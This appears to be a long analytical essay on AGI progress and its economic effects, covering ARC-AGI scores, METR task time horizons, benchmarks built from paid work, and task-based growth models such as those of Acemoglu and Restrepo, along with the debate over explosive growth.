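ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years. Scores hardly moved between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, even though pretraining compute grew enormously. Specialised systems did better, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition result rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. o3 then raised scores further with large-scale reinforcement learning and long reasoning, at very high cost. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore good evidence against scaling pretraining alone and in favour of scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning time.

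Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The table's 2025 results come from IntuitionLabs, and its December 2026 results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July the verified record was 7.78%, and two months later Astra nearly completed the test.

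The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on software that preserves a model's reasoning between requests. In the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. The software mattered more than thinking time for the original Astra, which scored 96.7% with it even when reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best score in the standard set-up.

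Smaller models have also done well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on one graphics card. The agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and they were not trained on the test games. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, which fits poorly with both pure scaling and the idea that one missing breakthrough held models back.

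It is less certain that these scores measure the ability to learn, as Chollet intended. The test games are hidden, so a model can't memorise them, but developers can train it on many similar games. The action count leaves out that experience, which Chollet's definition would include. ARC Prize said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only repeat what they have seen, because the system had to work out the rules of each hidden game without being told them.

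### The abstraction barrier and the 1911 test

Inferring the rules of a small game is easier than inventing a concept that changes a science. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. LLMs learn mostly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The people who first developed these concepts extracted them from raw measurements. LLMs can recombine the concepts very well, but on this view they lack a way to extract new ones from such measurements.

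They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual number of tokens, all from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person living before Newton could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many scientists more than two centuries, with the help of new instruments. The thought experiment therefore sets a standard far above human-level AGI and is mainly relevant to ASI. Lerchner also makes a stronger claim, that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to reality. That claim depends on a disputed view of what experience contributes. The weaker claim, that training on human text doesn't produce this ability, is easier to test.

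Demis Hassabis's Einstein Test, in which a system must come up with general relativity from what was known in 1911, is fairer. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took him until 1915. A system that did this would have made a major conceptual advance, though it would have built on ideas and observations that were already published.

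A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1912 than frontier models train on, and the system might fail for lack of data. A success would be convincing only if the training data contained no later knowledge, for instance in a modern preface to an old book. Hassabis puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%, according to Transformer.

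Genewein and colleagues expect that, if the barrier is real, a system would have to form concepts from sensor data and test them by acting in the world. Experiments would then limit its speed, because chemical reactions and biological processes don't speed up with more compute.

A related remedy is to train systems from experience without human data. Ineffable Intelligence, a startup founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, has raised over $1 billion to do this. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way, but it had the exact rules and millions of perfectly simulated games, which nobody can supply for the whole physical world.

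### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether AI can go beyond human ideas. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and therefore how prime numbers are distributed. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December.

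VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products, and for a 20-by-20 table each sum has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, terms. Some terms in the determinant have minus signs, which allows a shortcut of a few thousand operations. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut as tables grow. Proving it requires ruling out every possible method of calculation, including those nobody has thought of.

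The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres for which no smooth match exists.

These proofs started with existing concepts, since people had already posed all three problems and defined the objects in them. Exotic spheres were also a familiar idea, because John Milnor had found some in seven dimensions in 1956. So none of the results came from raw observation, and none passes anything like the 1911 test.

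Within mathematics, though, the evidence goes against a strict barrier. Experts had tried the standard methods on these problems for decades, so a proof had to contain something they had missed. A computer check can't show whether what they missed counts as a new concept, because every definition in a formal proof is shorthand for older ones. Replacing each new term with its definition would give a much longer proof of the same theorem. New concepts are therefore never strictly necessary in mathematics, but they can make a proof short enough to find. Anyone who dismisses these proofs as recombination would have to dismiss most human mathematics for the same reason.

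The proofs are weaker evidence about fields where programs can't check the answer. Suppose one in a million of a system's ideas is right. With a proof checker, it can test three million ideas and has a 95% chance of finding a correct one. In a science where each idea needs a year-long experiment, the same system would almost never find one. Physics lies between the two. In 1911, a candidate theory of gravity could be checked against Mercury's orbit in minutes, but many wrong theories can be adjusted to fit a single number. Someone still has to judge which theories are worth an expedition to photograph an eclipse.

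ARC Prize's organisers make a similar distinction. According to Faisal, they think frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Theorems about limits at any scale

Some critics claim to have proved that scaling must fall short. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) presents several such theorems. According to the first, for any list of language models that a computer could generate, however large the models are, there is a computable set of right answers on which every model in the list makes at least one mistake.

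The proof uses an old method called diagonalisation. The models are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so are all possible questions. The right answer to each question is then defined as the opposite of the answer given by the model with the same number. For example, if model 0 answers "yes" to question 0, the right answer is "no". Every model is therefore wrong about the question that shares its number.

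The argument is valid, but its proof defines the right answers as the opposite of whatever the models answer, so they don't depend on facts about the world. Nothing implies that the answers to questions in medicine, law or engineering are arranged this way. And because the set of answers is computable, some program that isn't on the list gets all of them right.

A second theorem extends the result by showing that each model makes infinitely many mistakes, which is also less serious than it sounds. A model that failed only on questions numbered 1, 10, 100 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only seven in the first million questions. The relevant measure for AGI is how often a system fails on the tasks people actually do, and a worst-case theorem gives no information about that.

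Mohsin and colleagues also use Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. An LLM that always answers must therefore get infinitely many such questions wrong. But nobody knows a way for people to answer all of them either, and a system can decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues also show that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts. A human brain can't either, and a model can look up facts it hasn't stored.

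As the paper states, its first two theorems hold for any architecture and training procedure. They would apply equally to a JEPA, a neurosymbolic system or whatever replaces the transformer, so they can't show that LLMs need replacing. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds that neural networks can't reach AGI at any scale, but its argument depends largely on whether neural networks truly understand. The definitions of AGI used by Legg and Hassabis depend on what a system can do.

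## Whether progress on tasks predicts the replacement of workers

An AI system can do well on every test in a field without replacing any workers, because jobs include work that the tests leave out. People who argue from test results to job losses usually extrapolate from a chart by METR, which shows AI models completing increasingly long software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The trend is well established for self-contained technical tasks. It would predict the replacement of workers only if AI's performance on the other parts of their jobs followed a similar trend, and for some of those parts nobody has yet found such a trend.

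### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finished in two hours and another in eight, the length would be √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. An agent is a model with tools and software that lets it act in steps.

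METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, calls h the 50% time horizon. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), as METR (2026) shows in an analysis of its own method.

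An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The trend up to November 2026

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about two hours for o3, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It wrote that agents would be able to do many kinds of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. With a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record.

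Recent models have improved faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which means eightfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold growth for a doubling time of seven months.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes progress that is fast and increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task models can complete, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Week-long tasks arrived about 20 months after METR published its forecast, slightly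 before the earliest date it gave. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Before the update, METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the model's estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few machine-learning problems.

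The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

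Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when leading models were moving from two-minute to 30-minute tasks. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

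Forecasters can't tell from these data whether the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale or curves upwards. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits both shapes to the data. The straight line reaches month-long tasks in September 2028, and the upward curve in November 2027.

Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would have to double 5.6 times to reach one working year, or 2,000 hours. That would take until mid-2028 at the recent pace and until early 2030 at the older one. Both dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's.

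### What happens when half the time is not enough

Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is p^n. With p = 99.9%, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps but a 99% chance of completing only 10. The ratio between the two lengths doesn't depend on p:

ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

If every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%. To complete the 693-step task 99% of the time, it would have to fail on one step in about 69,000 instead of one in 1,000. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes cuts its effective failure rate tenfold, so better self-checking can greatly lengthen the horizon.

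In 2025, Toby Ord proposed that AI agents have a constant failure rate during a task, and found that this model fitted METR's early data reasonably well. It fits Opus 4.6 less well. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or 3.9 hours, but on METR's curve it is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could hand those over, even though its average success rate looked poor. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* notes that "80% success" can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a random task of that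 length, and the two definitions give very different time horizons.

The other reason is that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to the fitted value.

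METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives 10 minutes. If the 99% horizon doubles every four months, it would take nearly four years to reach the present 50% horizon starting from 20 seconds, or two years starting from 10 minutes.

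*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate understates progress towards human level, because people are unreliable at long tasks too. If experts finish only half of the week-long projects they attempt, a model that finishes half has caught up with them.

How reliable an employer needs an agent to be depends largely on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a worker eight hours, and an agent succeeds at it in half of its attempts. If checking the result takes an hour and the worker does the task whenever the agent fails, the worker spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours on it and saves three. If checking takes four hours, the agent saves no time.

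### Shorter horizons inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do the work of the companies' own researchers, and the time horizons are far shorter than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

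Familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap. METR times people who are as new to each project as the agents are. In the 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. Dividing a 40-hour horizon by those factors gives two to eight hours of a maintainer's time, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because the factors come from a handful of issues in METR's own software.

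Naam (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, the ratio for OpenAI is 133, with an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

The figure of 133 is probably too high. Naam infers METR's side of the comparison, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, from ECI scores. If the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about four hours, and the ratio falls to 20. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.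 On the curve for Opus 4.6, that alone shortens the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 22.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This widening gap matters more for forecasts than a constant one, which would only delay automation. But the comparison covers only four months, and the internal figure understates agents' progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve. They probably do, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

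Results vary too much within one research department for a single time horizon to describe them. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but on 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

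### Tests built from paid work

Researchers have also built tests from paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects from freelancers, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure doesn't indicate their present level.

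Results were very different on GDPval, which OpenAI released a month earlier. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than the professional's about 39% of the time. That share reached 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

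GPT-5 produced acceptable work on only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference from its GDPval result is that a project may need several products, all of which must be good enough. If a project needs four and each independently has a 39% chance of being good enough, the whole project succeeds 2.3% of the time. Most GDPval products are documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the index's freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often delivered damaged or incomplete files. GDPval also supplies the relevant background in the prompt. When OpenAI shortened the prompts so that the model had to work out more of the context itself, GPT-5 did worse.

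In software, a model's score can depend heavily on how its work is graded. SWE-bench asks models to fix real problems in open-source projects and accepts any change that passes the tests. Maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, so a high score on this kind of test can still leave people with a lot of work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

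In the most recent test of this sort, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI is a small research organisation and does not represent the whole economy, but its staff should be among the easier workers to replace because they know how to use AI and work almost entirely on computers.

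### What jobs contain that the tests leave out

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Suppose one essential part of a job has a horizon 100 times shorter than software does. That part would reach today's software horizon in 27 months if both horizons double every four months, or in almost four years if they double every seven. If the horizon for that part isn't growing, the software trend can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do it. Even before AI can do a whole job, employers can cut staff by giving the remaining work to fewer people. If AI does 80% of each of five similar jobs, one person may be able to do the rest.

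The best-documented gap is on tasks with unclear goals. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, a task with no fixed right answer. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier evidence was more favourable. The 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, those tasks still had answers that METR could score, and choosing a worthwhile research question has no such answer. Progress on such tasks probably needs a new source of training feedback, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result.

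Agents' lack of local knowledge seems more likely to delay the replacement of workers than to prevent it. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, an agent's time horizon must double two to four more times before it can do a given amount of an insider's work, which would take 9 to 17 months at the recent pace. This estimate applies to knowledge that an agent can get from documents and code. Skills that workers develop only through months of practice depend on continual learning, which a longer horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't measure.

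In most of these tests the agent works alone, so they give little evidence of how well it would work with colleagues. Models can learn structured conversation. In 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer fix a telephone fault. But the simulated customer has a fixed problem and no reason to mislead anyone. In its June 2026 progress report, METR found that agents at AI companies could finish software projects of days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries. Present methods will probably be enough for routine customer service and handovers between colleagues. Negotiation and management may need abilities that current training doesn't reward, though nobody has measured the trend in either well enough to tell.

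Slow feedback is harder to overcome with more compute. A manager may learn only after two years whether a new product was a good idea, and by then many other things have changed. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with clear results, and a company can't launch the same product dozens of times to compare plans. Simulations could help where they are accurate. Otherwise, a system has to learn from very few examples, as good managers do. Trends in the length of software tasks that models can complete don't measure how quickly models are gaining that ability.

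AI seems to be improving more slowly at physical work. METR's 2025 comparison of fields estimated that Tesla's self-driving system was improving at 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Even if AI replaced every remote worker, most jobs would still include tasks that need a body, and robots can't practise those tasks as cheaply as a model can practise programming.

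## From automated tasks to higher productivity

Productivity is the output an economy gets from its workers and capital. It can stay almost flat while AI speeds up many tasks, if the work AI doesn't speed up delays everything else. Some people therefore claim that AI's economic effects need "new growth curves", and that nobody can predict them by extending today's trends. The phrase can mean at least three things.

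### What a new growth curve can mean

A growth curve can describe how a single technology spreads, with use rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off in an S shape. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, writes that electricity spread from the 1890s, overtook steam power around 1920 and had replaced it by the 1940s. A new curve in this sense starts with a new technology. LeCun's call for a different architecture comes close to this form of the claim.

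Firms can own a technology for years before it makes them more productive. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow noted that rapid investment in computers had done little to raise measured productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the large IT investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work, built new skills and decentralised decisions. Rinehart similarly expects AI to change the economy greatly, but only after businesses have spent years, often decades, rebuilding themselves around it.

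The most ambitious version of the claim is that AI could speed up growth across the whole economy. Output per person in rich countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that this pattern need not continue, because world growth sped up over longer periods. They think AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution if it crosses a threshold such as AGI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu go further and give roughly even odds that growth would become at least ten times faster if AGI arrives this century.

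A firm can reorganise around today's AI models without any new technology. In a simple economic model, either reorganisation or new technology can make a country much richer without permanently raising its growth rate.

### The task model

Economists often describe production as a large set of tasks that people or machines can do. Trammell and Korinek write output as:

Y = (∫₀¹ Y_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

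Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one limits how much the others can add to output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited recipes still needs cooks.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use σ = 0.5 for the American economy, though published estimates range from below one to above it. With this value, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

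Y = 1 / ∫₀¹ (1/Y_i) di

Suppose workers are spread evenly over all tasks, so that every Y_i is 1 and output is also 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, so 1/Y_i falls to zero for those tasks. If nobody changes jobs, the other half still contributes 0.5 × 1, and output rises to 1/0.5 = 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these tasks gets twice as much labour. Together the remaining tasks then contribute 0.5 × 0.5, and output rises to 1/0.25 = 4.

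The next table shows what happens if AI makes workers faster at half of the tasks without making those tasks free. "Workers move" means that labour shifts to wherever it adds most.

| Speed-up on half of the tasks | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

The first doubling of speed raises output by 37% if workers can move between tasks. Going from a 100-fold to a 200-fold speed-up adds only 5.5%, because the fast tasks have become so cheap that they account for about 9% of costs instead of half. AI's speed could therefore keep rising exponentially while each doubling added less to output.

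The second doubling, from 2 to 4, depends on people changing occupation. In past American data, only 19% of the unemployed managers, professionals, salespeople and office workers who found work did so outside those occupations. In the most extreme scenario Korinek and colleagues model, 17.9% of these workers are unemployed in 2030. Such an economy would for a time be closer to the "stay put" column than to the other.

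### A higher level of output and a faster rate of growth

Once AI does half of the tasks for free, output depends entirely on the other half. The economy is four times as large as it would have been, but if workers get 2% better at the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year, just as it did before.

The move to the higher level can still look like a change in the growth rate. If the quadrupling takes ten years and ordinary progress continues at 2%, output grows by about 17% a year for a decade and then slows to 2% again. Midway through that decade, an observer could not tell from the growth figures alone whether the faster growth would last.

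Growth stays faster only if automation continues. With σ = 0.5 and enough machines, output is proportional to the inverse square of the share of tasks that still need people. To get 2% growth from automation alone, the economy has to automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, since 1/0.99² ≈ 1.02. For 30% growth, it has to automate about 12% of them each year and keep up that pace as the easy tasks run out.

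Trammell and Korinek mention the possibility that automation, from looms to spreadsheets, may have driven growth for centuries. If so, AI could take over more and more tasks and merely continue the old trend.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known source of a low forecast. His method adds up the cost savings on individual tasks, each weighted by its share of spending. In the notation of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in productivity is roughly:

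labour's share of income × share of labour's tasks that AI affects × how often people use AI for them × saving each time

In their modest scenario for 2030, this is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7%. The economy also builds more capital in response, which brings the gain in output to 1.6%. They describe this as only slightly higher than Acemoglu's own estimate. The scenario assumes somewhat wider use of what AI can already do, with hardly any new abilities.

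The result is small because its inputs are small. The same formula gives a gain of 14% in the extreme scenario, where AI affects half of all labour tasks, people use it in 60% of cases, and productivity on those tasks more than doubles (a saving of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale). The exact solution is 13.4%. Acemoglu's critics therefore have little reason to attack the method, and they disagree with him instead about how much AI will do by a given date.

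Korinek and colleagues start all their scenarios from the same estimate, that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of workers' tasks and did about a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4% of the total.

| Scenario | Share of labour's tasks AI does in 2030 | Output above path without AI | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32.4% | 15.4% |

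The extreme scenario needs a roughly 20-fold increase in AI's share of the work within three and a half years. AI would also have to do nine tenths of that work on its own, and the tests of paid work suggest it is not yet reliable enough. The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, has an interest in large effects, but the researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

Even the 15.4% comes almost entirely from moving to a higher level of output. In that scenario, growth in the stock of ideas, which sustains long-run growth, rises only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. Korinek and colleagues warn that they leave out some ways AI could speed up research and further automation, so this rise is probably a lower bound.

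### Restrepo on bottleneck work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy with AGI, a case Acemoglu's forecast doesn't cover. Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

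He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If it left one such task to people, everything else would grow while that task stayed fixed, and it would soon pay to use compute there. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the world's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Total output is now the sum of what people and computers produce, so neither limits the other. When Q equals H, doubling compute raises output by 50%. When Q is 99 times H, doubling it raises output by 99%, so the economy eventually grows as fast as compute.

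This would be a lasting change in the growth rate, and it follows from Restrepo's assumption that compute can replace every kind of human work at a finite cost, including physical work through machines and social work such as therapy. Current models fall far short of that, most obviously in physical work.

The method would also not be enough without the hardware. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. By those estimates, the computers matched at most 100,000 brains, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. Computing capacity has grown a lot since then, but the gap suggests that people could remain important for years after the first AGI.

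Restrepo's result also doesn't mean that output would grow 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold does now. That pace depends on spending that can't keep rising so fast. He takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't explain where the money for it would come from.

### The argument over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising by 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every two years and eight months.

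The economic case for much faster growth starts with the fact that workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. In ordinary models, extra machines soon run short of people to operate them. If machines can do all the work, including making more machines, that limit disappears and growth depends on how much output the economy reinvests. Ideas add to the effect because any number of machines can use the same idea at once, so doubling both the machines that make goods and the machines that do research would more than double output. The economist Charles Jones found that if machines replace all labour in both activities, incomes in the model reach infinity in finite time.

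That result needs AI to do nearly everything, including building power stations, robots and chip factories. The machines would also have to pay for themselves very quickly. Korinek and colleagues use a capital stock worth about 3.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital yields about 29 cents of output a year. If the economy saves a quarter of its output, capital grows by about 7% a year before subtracting wear and tear. For capital to grow by 30% at the same saving rate, each dollar of it would have to yield $1.20 a year. Saving more would lower the required yield, and automation could raise the actual yield by removing the need for workers, but nobody has shown that robots and data centres can come close to yielding that much.

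Rinehart objects that explosive growth requires adoption without friction, with instant permits for data centres and businesses that switch to new methods immediately. This overstates what 30% growth requires, since firms could take several years to adapt and the economy could still reach that rate later. The objection is stronger against the infinite incomes in Jones's model. Rinehart also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who notes that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of normal progress. Clancy doubts that any growth model remains reliable so far outside the experience it was built to explain, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

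The most serious objection concerns the physical world. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. They argue that the two are complements. Better software can reduce waste in a car factory, but the machines still limit how many cars it makes. In the task model, if intelligence work is the half that becomes free, output can at most quadruple, however capable AI becomes.

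Their argument depends on robots improving much more slowly than software. If AI learned to design and run good robots cheaply, it would remove that bottleneck too. Land and raw materials would be the next limit, and Trammell and Korinek show that if nothing can substitute for them well enough, output approaches a ceiling even with full automation. That ceiling could be far above today's output, so the possibility of one is a weak argument against a few decades of very fast growth.

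Kording, a computational neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, think the disagreement between their fields is about the value of this one parameter. Economists who expect mild effects can justify that view by assuming physical and intelligence work are complements, while AI researchers who expect an explosion can assume they are substitutes. Current evidence favours the economists in the near term, because AI has made much less progress with physical work than with text and code.

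### Evidence from software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using other AI tools in private.

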